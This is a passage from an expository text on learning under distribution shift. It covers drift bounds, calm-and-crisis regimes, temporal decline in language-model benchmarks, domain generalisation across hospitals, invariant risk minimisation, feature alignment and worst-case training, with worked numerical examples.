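### Slow drift

When change follows no pattern but is slow, a learner can at least keep up with it. Theorists have studied this case since the early 1990s, in work by Helmbold, Long and Bartlett among others. Suppose each example comes from a slightly different distribution, and from one example to the next no event's probability changes by more than Δ. The learner trains on the r most recent examples, using a hypothesis class with VC dimension d. As Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise the result, its error exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by at most about

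√(d/r) + rΔ,

up to constant factors. The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as r grows. The second is the error from using outdated examples, which grows with r. If d is 10 and Δ is one in a million, the bound behaves as follows, leaving out the constants:

| Most recent examples used | Sampling term | Drift term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
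| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

Using all 100,000 examples is slightly worse than using only the last 1,000. The best window gives a total proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that rate in general. If the distribution did not change, enough data would bring the total as close to zero as we like. With drift, the minimum total for a given class falls only if the drift slows down, and halving it requires the drift to be eight times slower.

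Until recently, engineers had to know the amount of drift, Δ, to choose the window. Mazzetto and Upfal removed this requirement with a method that starts from the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r, and it stops when the two differ by more than sampling error can explain. The result is nearly as good as if engineers had known Δ.

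The guarantee holds for the distribution at the moment training ends. If the distribution keeps drifting by no more than Δ per case, the error can grow by up to Δ per case, so after another 100,000 cases it could be 10 percentage points higher. Even this weaker guarantee requires a limit on future drift, which a method that uses only past examples can't provide.

### Calm and crisis

Some changes are abrupt, such as the start of an epidemic or a financial crash. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models them as switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime, each with its own fixed distribution. Let e₀ be a model's error in calm periods and e₁ its error in crises. If crises make up a share π of the training distribution and a share π′ of the future one, the errors on the two mixtures are (1 − π)e₀ + πe₁ and (1 − π′)e₀ + π′e₁.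 Subtracting the first from the second gives

extra error = (π′ − π)(e₁ − e₀).

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of calm cases and 30% of crisis cases. If the share of crisis cases rises from 10% to 30%, its overall error rate increases by 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points. The error rate would not change if the share of crisis cases stayed the same or if the model did equally well on both kinds of case. This calculation assumes that the next crisis will resemble the earlier ones.

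A model trained only on calm data has no such earlier crises to learn from. Poudel proves a lower bound on its excess error that is proportional to the probability of a crisis in the next period. More calm data does not reduce this bound. The proof follows the argument about worlds A and B, with crises in place of children's films.

Long records can also contain little information about crises. Suppose a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis day has a 4% chance of being followed by a calm one. By Poudel's formula, 2,000 trading days (about eight years) then amount to only ten nearly independent blocks.

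Poudel applied the formula to 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using a statistical model to label each day as calm or crisis. Poudel trained five kinds of predictor on eight years of data to forecast whether an index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. This gave 84 pairs of training and test periods. For each pair, Poudel calculated a penalty, |π′ − π| multiplied by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell crisis days from calm ones.

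When the penalty was calculated with the test period's actual crisis share, its rank correlation with the size of the extra error was 0.729 (1 would mean that both put the 84 pairs in the same order). When the crisis share was estimated from the training period alone, the correlation was 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. The penalty could therefore be measured only once the test period's crisis share was known.

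The correlation is high partly because the extra error and the penalty share a factor. Poudel calculated the extra error as |π′ − π| times the difference between crisis and calm error in the test period, and the penalty is |π′ − π| times a number that stayed close to 0.93. The shared factor tends to make them rise and fall together, so the correlation does not show how much of a model's real loss of accuracy came from a change in the frequency of crises.

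The correlation is low partly because the estimate used the chance that a calm day leads to a crisis day instead of the share of crisis days over the next two years. A better forecast of that share might raise the correlation. But using the crisis share in the training data as the forecast would make π′ equal to π, so the estimate would always predict no extra error.

### Dated benchmarks and language models

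In 2022 Yao and co-workers released Wild-Time, a collection of dated data sets that lets researchers train on earlier years and test on later ones. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, used sets from this collection, including yearbook portraits, satellite images and academic papers, together with several news tasks. They asked whether one can extrapolate a model itself. If a network's weights moved in some direction between last month and this month, perhaps next month's weights lie further along the same line:

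next weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights).

Neither this method nor averaging past models consistently beat using the latest model. The best value of α was sometimes negative, and in those cases a step back towards the older model would have been better than a step forward. One reason is that very different weights can produce the same predictions, so the weights need not change smoothly even when the world does. Slightly shrinking the latest weights was the only method that consistently avoided making results worse. The networks were small by current standards, with 70 to 770 million parameters.

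Using the latest model also leads to some loss of performance. Madaan and colleagues compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 30% higher than the updated model's.

Language models do worse on text written after their training period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites work from 2021 which found that increasing model size alone did not solve this problem. It also cites a 2022 study of eight tasks, in which further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance.

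Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text from 2013 onwards, using three large collections, and tested every model on every year. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they compared each score with that of the model trained on the test year. Performance fell steadily as the gap between training and test years grew. It fell more when models predicted later text, which is the direction that matters in use, than when they predicted earlier text.

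Part of the shift came from how the text was gathered. The sharpest changes in subject matter occurred in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded to cover many more websites. A learner could hardly have anticipated that decision from patterns in the earlier text.

Leading models do not always do worse on newer material. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model wrote from scientific papers published over 26 months, and found no drop in performance after the training cutoff for any of them. On a coding benchmark where others had reported such a drop, rewording the questions without changing their solutions removed it. The drop is therefore very unlikely to have come from newer problems being harder, since the underlying problems stayed the same. Thomas and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models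 rose with the date of the material on a set of news questions and fell on a test of predicting scientific citations. The news questions end in 2020, long before the models' release, so a trend over time can reflect differences in the material as well as a model's age.

The drop is clearest where the right answer has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight language models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models did much worse on questions that required the current answer, and often gave the outdated one, which dominates the older literature in their training data. The paper also cites FreshBench, a dated benchmark on which newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on tasks about the future.

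New facts cause a different kind of error, in which models mistake true information for false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models can recognise false citations, including on papers from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-alarm rate of 59.5% on the recent papers, while some other models did much better. Rewording the instructions changed the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a single figure for a model's performance on new material can be misleading.

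A model's future accuracy is easier to anticipate than the future data. Thomas and colleagues followed 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks and found that the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. With monthly scores the reduction was about a fifth, and standard time-series methods reduced the error further. These forecasts also helped pick the model that would do best in the next period. They depend on a steady supply of newly labelled cases. On a coding benchmark, the typical error more than doubled when the latest available score was a year old instead of a month old.

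## How much does it help to train on several distributions?

A learner that cannot predict how its data will change can still learn from how they already vary. A pneumonia model trained at a hundred hospitals has data from many scanners, patient groups and referral habits, and the next hospital may differ from these hundred no more than they differ from one another. The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues hints at this benefit. Its model trained at two hospitals did better on the Indiana films than the one trained only at Mount Sinai, though the difference could be chance. Theorists have asked how many domains a learner needs, and how many cases from each.

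### Domains as a random sample

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) models domains as random draws from a distribution over domains, or meta-distribution. For example, the model first draws a hospital at random, then draws films from that hospital. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits this two-stage model to work by Baxter from 1997 and 2000. The training domains and the target domain all come from the same meta-distribution, so the PAC requirement of a common source holds again, but for hospitals instead of films.

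Each hospital now counts as one example. Suppose a model's error varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If we estimate its average error over all hospitals from N random ones, the standard error is at least 5/√N points. That is 1.6 points for ten hospitals and 0.5 for a hundred, even if each supplies a million films. The error bound of Blanchard and colleagues has the same form. One term shrinks as the number of cases per domain grows, but another, of order 1/√N, shrinks only as the number of domains grows.

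A single training domain is therefore a sample of one. If a model fixed in advance does well at one randomly chosen hospital, we can be 95% confident only that it does well at 5% of hospitals or more. To be equally confident that it does well at 95% of them, we would have to see it succeed at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals. If the learner chooses the model after seeing the hospitals, the finite-class formula applies, with hospitals in place of films. The formula gives 369 hospitals for a million predictors, 99% confidence and a failure rate of at most 5% of hospitals, and each hospital must have enough films to measure every predictor's error there.

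The motivating example in the 2011 paper was sorting blood cells, where each patient is a domain. An expert had marked the lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) in samples from 35 people. Blanchard and his co-authors trained on 1,000 cells from each of ten people and tested on the other 25. Ordinary training on the pooled cells mislabelled 2.32% of the test cells. Their method, which also uses the new patient's unlabelled cells to adapt to that patient, mislabelled 2.29%. That is three fewer errors per ten thousand cells, although the 2017 version reports that the method also beat pooling on other data sets.

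Unlabelled inputs can be enough if the distribution of a domain's inputs determines its labelling rule. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, in that case, the best predictor of the kind they study does as well on each new domain as one built with full knowledge of that domain. They consider the condition plausible for blood cells, because experts label the cells by looking at plots of the unlabelled measurements. The condition fails for the children's films, which looked the same in worlds A and B but had opposite labels.

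### Low error on nearly every domain

A low average error can hide complete failure at some hospitals. An average of 25% could mean no mistakes at three quarters of the hospitals and nothing but mistakes at the rest. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, therefore set a stricter goal. The learner must return a predictor h whose error is at most τ on all but a share γ of domains:

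Pr[err_D(h) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − γ, with D drawn from the meta-distribution.

It must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. The only assumption about how the domains are related is that some predictor in the hypothesis class has an error below τ by a margin ρ on every domain.

Ordinary training can miss this goal even with unlimited data. In an example from the paper, one predictor has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has an error of 0 on half of the domains and 0.5 on the other half. With equal amounts of data from each domain, ordinary training picks the uneven predictor, because its average error is 0.25. If τ is 0.3, that predictor fails on half of all domains. (A hospital network that cares only about the total number of mistakes should still prefer it.)

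Dwork and colleagues instead choose the predictor whose worst error on any training domain is lowest. In the example, this min-max rule rules out the uneven predictor as soon as the sample includes one domain where its error is 0.5. The chance that the sample includes no such domain is 1 in 2 with one random domain and 1 in 1,024 with ten.

The number of domains required depends on what the paper calls the domain shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension that applies to domains instead of points. A hypothesis class shatters a set of domains if, however they are divided into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below τ − ρ on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension, G, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. If a class shatters ten hospitals, good results at five of them give no information about the other five,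 because the class contains predictors that do well at those five and succeed or fail at the others in every combination.

After training on k random domains, the min-max predictor fails on a share of new domains of order at most

(G log²k + log(1/δ)) / k.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general, although proving it may require adding a few domains to the family.

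Similar domains make G small. Suppose hospitals come in c kinds and, for every predictor, the error at a hospital and the error at a typical hospital of the same kind differ by at most half the margin. Then G is at most c, however many hospitals there are. Even without this similarity, G is at most of order d log(1/ρ), where d is the VC dimension. Any class that can be learned on one domain can therefore also be learned across domains, given enough domains.

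The logarithm appears because a class can shatter more domains than points. Threshold rules on a line have a VC dimension of 1, so they can shatter only one point. But domains can be built so that, as the threshold moves along the line, its error alternates between just below and just above 0.3. The error can alternate at different rates on different domains, like the digits of a binary counter, so that every combination of above and below occurs at some threshold. In the paper's construction, thresholds shatter four domains with a margin of 0.01 and seven with a margin of 0.001.

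These results are hard to turn into a number of hospitals for a real project. The dimension G is generally difficult to compute, as Dwork and her co-authors acknowledge, and at 100 hospitals the factor log²k is already about 21. The problem is worse for large neural networks. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier bound by Gouk and co-workers, which includes a term for how well the model class can fit random labels on a set with one case from each domain. If a network can fit any labelling of a hundred films, this bound gives it no guarantee from a hundred hospitals, however many films each one supplies.

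Wang and colleagues assume covariate shift and require each target domain to stay close to the average of all domains, instead of adding more domains. They measure closeness by C, the largest value, over the target domains, of the average squared density ratio between a domain and that average. If children supply 10% of films on average and 40% at an otherwise typical hospital, C for that hospital is 2. For a children's hospital C is 10, and it would be infinite if the average contained no children. They apply the measure to a network's internal representation of the films, so a representation that makes hospitals look more alike lowers C. An engineer still has to know how far the target might lie from the average.

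### Domains chosen by an adversary

Hospitals that share their data tend to be large, urban and well funded, while the places that most need a ready-made model may be small rural clinics. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, therefore drop the assumption that domains are drawn at random and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. They call the general problem adversarial domain generalisation.

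No method can promise a low target error in this setting. The adversary could make all the training domains identical and the target quite different, so a hundred domains would teach no more than one. Dwork and colleagues ask instead that the learner do as well as the evidence permits. They assume that some "universal" predictor in the class has an error of at most α on every training domain. Each training domain then eliminates the predictors whose error on it exceeds a somewhat higher threshold, β. The learner has to return a predictor h that, for every possible target T, satisfies

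err_T(h) ≤ (the largest err_T(f) of any surviving predictor f) + ε.

The guarantee compares h only with the worst survivor because the training domains give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. Any preference, such as one for rules with few features, is an added assumption. The guarantee ensures that h does well on the target if every survivor does, but it is vacuous if even one survivor gets every target case wrong, because it then allows h to do the same.

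The cat and dog photos show both outcomes. Suppose a hundred photographers each supply a domain, and the top-left pixel is red in all their photos. A rule that labels these photos correctly but reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow fits all hundred domains, so the guarantee allows an error of 100% on a target with yellow pixels. Adding one photographer whose photos have a yellow pixel there would eliminate that rule. In this setting, the benefit of more domains depends on how many wrong rules they eliminate, and a hundred similar domains may eliminate no more than a single domain would.

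### How many labelled cases

Any survivor satisfies the guarantee, so the learner only has to find one. With k training domains, this takes a total number of labelled cases of order

βkd / (β − α)²,

leaving out logarithms and a term for the failure probability δ. Dwork and colleagues also consider a relaxed version in which a predictor survives if it fails on no more than a share γ of the training domains. The total then no longer depends on the number of domains:

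βd / (γ(β − α)²).

The table gives both totals for a class with VC dimension 50, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, up to constants and logarithms.

| Training domains (k) | Error of the universal predictor (α) | Cases needed, no failures allowed | Cases needed, 5% failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

The figure of 50,000 is 500 cases from each of a hundred hospitals. Ordinary PAC learning needs roughly 500 cases at a single hospital to rule out predictors with an error above 10%. The learner needs that many from every hospital because a predictor may fail at only one of them, and data from the other 99 would not reveal the failure. In the relaxed version, a predictor has to be ruled out only if it fails at six or more of the hundred, so random checks soon find a hospital where it fails. One of the paper's methods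 repeatedly picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of cases and records which predictors do badly on it. It then returns the predictor with the fewest bad batches.

The relaxed test can accept a rule that fails on rare domains. If only one photographer in a hundred supplies photos with a yellow pixel, the reversing rule fails on 1% of the training domains and still passes. Allowing a few failures makes sense if the unusual domains are faulty, but it is a mistake if one of them is the only domain that resembles the target.

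In the case that proves the lower bound for the strict version, each predictor copies one feature of the input. One feature has error α at every hospital. Each of the others also has error α everywhere except at a single hospital, where its error is slightly above β. On the target, the first feature is always right and the others are right half the time. The training domains identify the right feature uniquely, but the strict version is still demanding because the learner has to find, for each of the other features, the one hospital where it does worse.

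Finding one predictor that does well on k known distributions takes far fewer cases, because the number grows like k + d instead of kd (150 instead of 5,000 in the example). But methods for that problem may return a majority vote among several predictors, which can lie outside the hypothesis class. The comparison with the survivors then does not cover it. If the class contains all such votes and β is more than twice α, the k + d bound applies here too.

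In the worst case, a few labelled cases from the target do not reduce the need for training data from elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues prove that the amount needed stays essentially the same until the number of labelled target cases reaches the order of d/ε², which is 5,000 for d = 50 and ε = 0.1. By then, target data alone would be enough. (If some predictor is perfect on the target, the figure is d/ε, or 500.) A small target sample can still help with easier problems, such as the earlier choice between "always 1" and "always 0".

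The relaxed version also reduces the number of labelled cases needed to learn from randomly drawn domains. In Dwork and colleagues' 2025 analysis, the min-max method estimates every predictor's error at every hospital. Estimating these errors to within 5 percentage points at a hundred hospitals takes about 24,000 labelled cases from each, or 2.4 million in all, again ignoring constant factors. Learning from random batches takes about 10,000 in total with the settings in the table. The learner still needs as many hospitals as before, and its predictor may fail at an additional share γ of new ones.

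Older work on learning many related tasks also supports using many domains with few cases each. In Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), tasks share a set of learned features with W adjustable weights, and each task has q output weights of its own. With N tasks, a number of cases of order q + W/N is sufficient for each. If W is 10,000 and q is 10, this is about 10,000 cases for one task alone, 110 for each of a hundred tasks, and 20 for each of a thousand. These figures are upper bounds, and proving that joint learning needs fewer cases would also require a matching lower bound. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) similarly concludes that a few examples from many subpopulations can greatly improve learning on all of them, including those with plenty of data. But a new task in Baxter's model still needs about q labelled cases to set its own output weights,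 which domain generalisation does not provide.

### When the new domain is a future year

A hospital could treat each of its past ten years as a domain. Under the random-draw model, the order of the years carries no information, so next year is as likely to resemble the first year as the last. The model therefore gives a 1 in 11 chance that next year's patients will have a higher average age than those of any of the past ten years. In a town whose population is ageing steadily, this is close to certain. An engineer can look for such trends in the records, but the records can't show a trend that begins next year.

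Even if years were random draws, a fixed model that did well in all ten years observed could still, at 95% confidence, fail in up to 26% of years. A hundred hospitals observed in 2026 provide a hundred draws for judging how the model would do at another hospital that year, but only one draw for judging how it would do in 2027. A new disease or a revised definition of pneumonia may reach all the hospitals at once, and then none of their past films would show its effect.

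The adversarial guarantee also covers next year, because it holds for every target. But it depends on which predictors the training data rule out, and data from before 2030 can't rule out the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, however many mines supply the stones. Training on several domains helps with the future when the differences among today's domains resemble future changes. If the population is ageing, hospitals that already treat many old patients can stand in for a typical hospital in the next decade. To choose those hospitals deliberately, the engineer has to guess that patients' ages will change.

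## Can a method find the features that stay reliable?

Data from several hospitals rule out predictors that fail at one of them, and also show which relations between features and labels vary between hospitals. Several methods use this variation to separate invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain considered, from spurious features, which predict the label in training but not in the target. The best-known of these are based on an idea about causes.

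### Why causes should transfer

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the severity of a lung infection on admission, y, from two numbers in the patient's file. One is exposure to smoke, x₁, which makes the infection worse. The other is the dose of a drug, x₂, which doctors choose after examining the patient. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed equations that fit this story, with every quantity measured from its average:

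- x₁ is random, with variance σ²
- y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²
- x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

With σ² = 10, the best linear rule that uses both numbers is y ≈ (x₁ + 10x₂)/11, with a mean squared error of 0.91. The rule that uses only the cause, y ≈ x₁, has a mean squared error of 10. If the hospital then starts giving every patient the average dose, the first rule's error rises to 18.3, while the second's stays at 10 because the new policy does not change how smoke affects the lungs. If the hospital instead gave everyone ever larger doses, the first rule's error could grow without limit.

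Relying on causes therefore means ignoring the dose, which makes the error eleven times as large as long as doctors prescribe as before. The argument also assumes that the change does not alter how the causes affect the label, but a new strain of the infection might alter this.

What causes what is less clear for images. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, so their relation should be stable as long as people judge in the same way. But if the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, both depend on the disease, and the probability of a tumour given the X-ray can change from one hospital to the next.

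### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the idea into a statistical procedure. If nothing interferes with the label itself, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of features with this property.

1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty one.
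2. For each subset, fit one linear regression to the pooled data, and test whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every domain.
3. Discard the subsets that fail the test at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
4. Return the features that belong to every remaining subset.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature on the returned list is a direct cause. This holds because the true set of causes passes a valid test with probability at least 1 − α. The list contains only features that belong to every subset that passes, so when the true set passes, every listed feature is in it.

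With a single domain, the method has nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the list of causes is empty. With unlimited data, adding domains can lengthen the list but not shorten it. The list may still be incomplete, and a predictor that uses only some of the causes may not be stable. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have about a million subsets.

Peters and colleagues tried the method on experiments in which biologists had switched off single genes. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which made the second gene a candidate cause.

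The guarantee does not hold when an intervention acts on the label or on a hidden variable that influences the label. In the smoke example, suppose σ², the variance of the noise in the severity, is 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. The errors of the correct rule, y ≈ x₁, then have those same variances, and with 200 patients from each hospital the test will almost certainly reject the rule. For a rule that uses only the dose, the error variance differs by about 2% between the hospitals, which the test will probably miss. The method would then wrongly return the dose as the cause of the infection's severity.

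### Learning the features as well

Invariant causal prediction needs features that could be causes, and single pixels are not. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the features together with the predictor, a method they call invariant risk minimisation (IRM). A network Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e(w∘Φ) be the average loss of the combination in domain e. The objective is to

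minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′ in every training domain e.

In the smoke example, the best coefficient for x₁ alone is 1 at both hospitals. The best coefficient for the dose alone is 0.952 at one and 0.976 at the other. No single classifier based on the dose alone is optimal at both, so the constraint excludes the dose. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the noise to differ between hospitals, because it compares the best predictions and not the spread of the errors.

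The objective has two levels, since checking each constraint means solving another minimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They let Φ produce the whole prediction, multiply it by a number w fixed at 1, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the derivative of that loss with respect to the scale is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

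The experiment now known as Colored MNIST tested the method on handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Each digit was then coloured red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

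| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training relied on colour because colour was the better predictor in both training domains. (No rule can average more than 85% on fresh images from those domains, so the 87.4% must include some memorised labels.) IRM produced a model that largely disregarded colour because its reliability differed between the two domains. The difference between 80% and 90% was enough to prepare the model for a test domain where the correlation was reversed. If colour had matched the label in 90% of the images in both training domains, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

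IRM's success on coloured digits depends on the set-up. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which gave a penalty weight λ of about 91,257. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original code on different coloured digits, where each label had two colours in the ratio 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network that saw grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tried variants in which colour was the stable feature and the digit the unstable one, and IRM's practical penalty failed most visibly on these. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) found that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the spurious correlation in training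 is strong, which is when an improvement on ordinary training is most needed.

### How many domains does it take?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when the full objective, with unlimited data from each domain, finds the invariant features. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. Some hidden features relate to it in the same way everywhere, while d_e others relate to it differently in each domain, and the input is a mixture of them all. If the mixture and the learned features are linear, the answer depends on E, the number of training domains:

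- If E > d_e, IRM uses only the invariant features (apart from degenerate cases).
- If E ≤ d_e, the best solution to the IRM problem uses spurious features as well.

An example with two hospitals and two spurious features shows why. Let y be the label. At hospital A, the first feature averages 2y and the second averages y. At hospital B, the first averages y and the second 2y. Both features have the same variance at both hospitals. Each feature is more reliable at one hospital than at the other, but their sum averages 3y at both. The sum therefore passes the test for invariance, and using it lowers the training loss because it carries extra information about the label. At a new hospital where both features average −y, the sum predicts the wrong label. If training had included a third hospital where both features average y, the sum would have failed the test because it averages 2y there, and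 no other combination of the two features would pass at all three.

Each training domain generally adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy, so a solution usually exists when there are as many spurious features as domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only spurious features can meet the constraint and still beat the invariant predictor in training. Judging by the number of features and domains, coloured digits are an easy case because they have one spurious feature and two training domains, although this count is only a guide because the images are not linear. X-rays are probably harder, because they can differ in scanner, exposure, posture, text markings and many other respects, and a project may have data from only five hospitals.

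When the mixture is not linear, more domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features within a region around each training domain's centre, and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, and a radius for each region about a fifth larger than the typical distance of a case from its centre, fewer than one training case in 30 trillion falls outside the regions, so the predictor's penalty is close to zero. In a new domain whose centre is far enough from the old ones, almost every case falls outside the regions, and the predictor is wrong on nearly all of them if the spurious correlations are strong enough and reversed there.

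This is the earlier argument about worlds A and B, applied to a training objective. It shows that the IRM penalty cannot exclude such a predictor, but it does not show that training a real network would produce one. It does not apply to the coloured digits, because every combination of digit and colour already occurs in training and only the frequencies change. Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ordinary training is too strong for cases like this.

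### What exactly has to stay the same

Later methods mostly change the quantity that must be equal across domains. Krueger and co-workers proposed penalising differences in average loss. This is simpler to compute, but it requires the label to be equally noisy in every domain. In the smoke example, the correct rule has an error of 10 at one hospital and 20 at the other and would incur a large penalty, while the rule based on the dose would incur almost none. Fishr compares the variances of the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their theorems to several of the early alternatives. Both Fishr and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which takes a causal approach to the nonlinear case, used the original coloured digits in their tests, so success there is weak evidence of how they would perform on data with many spurious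 features.

Requiring the wrong quantity to be invariant across training domains can fail to exclude unreliable features. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, studied a way of training networks that keeps the features of each class compact and those of different classes far apart. They trained such a network on photos in which 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, and it recognised only 10.9% of waterbirds on land. They then considered also requiring a single coding scheme to be optimal in all training domains. They proved that features taken entirely from the background can satisfy this requirement exactly and still give the wrong label in almost every case once the correlation reverses. The original IRM constraint would exclude those features if the background were more reliable in one training domain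 than in another, because the probability of the label given the background would then differ between the domains.

### Aligned features

An older approach, feature alignment, compares domains without using the labels. It trains a network to produce features with the same distribution in every domain, for instance by training a second network to predict which domain each case came from and training the first to make those predictions fail. The approach is motivated by the earlier bound on target error, which is the sum of the training error, half the divergence and the joint error λ. Alignment reduces the divergence, and ordinary training reduces the training error. In domain adaptation, the engineer aligns the training data with unlabelled target data, but in domain generalisation they can only align the training domains with each other and hope that the target matches too.

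Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that both reductions can succeed completely and leave the target error at 100%. Their training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. One simple rule, "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is right on both. Now let the network add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But in training the upper half has label 1, and in the target the lower half does. Whatever a predictor says about a feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other:

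err_S(h) + err_T(h) = 1 for every h.

A predictor with no training errors gets every target case wrong. The bound still holds because the alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1, but λ depends on target labels that the engineer does not have. A different alignment, which turns each target input x into 2 − x, would have matched target inputs to training inputs with the same labels. Without target labels, the engineer cannot tell from the data which alignment is right.

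Alignment also causes errors whenever the label frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues prove a general trade-off, and the X-ray study can illustrate a simple version of it. Pneumonia rates there were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any predictor that uses them must predict pneumonia equally often at both. Its error rate at each hospital is at least the difference between its prediction rate and the true pneumonia rate, so its two error rates add up to at least 33 percentage points. Alignment may also discard the best features. If smoke exposure differs between two cities, a network that aligns their data has to discard it, even though it is the only feature with a stable effect.

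### Training for the worst case

With a single training domain, none of these comparisons is possible. In *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an alignment method called CORAL scored exactly the same as ordinary training, as expected when there is nothing to align. Engineers can sometimes split one domain into several. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the split uses a variable that the label cannot influence, such as one fixed before the label is. Splitting patients by the treatment they later received could destroy the relation that the method is meant to find.

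The alternative is to imagine the other domains. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, start from an objective known as distributionally robust optimisation:

min over θ of max over {T : D(S, T) ≤ ρ} of E_T[loss(θ)].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D measures the distance between two distributions, and ρ is the largest distance considered. Training minimises the model's loss on the worst distribution in the set. This guarantees only that the loss on the real target will not exceed this worst case if the target belongs to the set. The engineer expresses all assumptions about the future through the choice of D and ρ.

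Suppose model A mislabels 4% of adults' films and 20% of children's, while model B mislabels 6% and 10%. Children's films make up 10% of the training set.

| Share of children | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 8.8% | 7.2% |

Ordinary training selects A. Worst-case training also selects A if the set allows up to 15% children, but it selects B if the limit is 30%. The films are the same in each case, and only the engineer's assumption about next year's patients differs. If the set allowed every possible distribution, it would include those with all labels reversed, and no model could be guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

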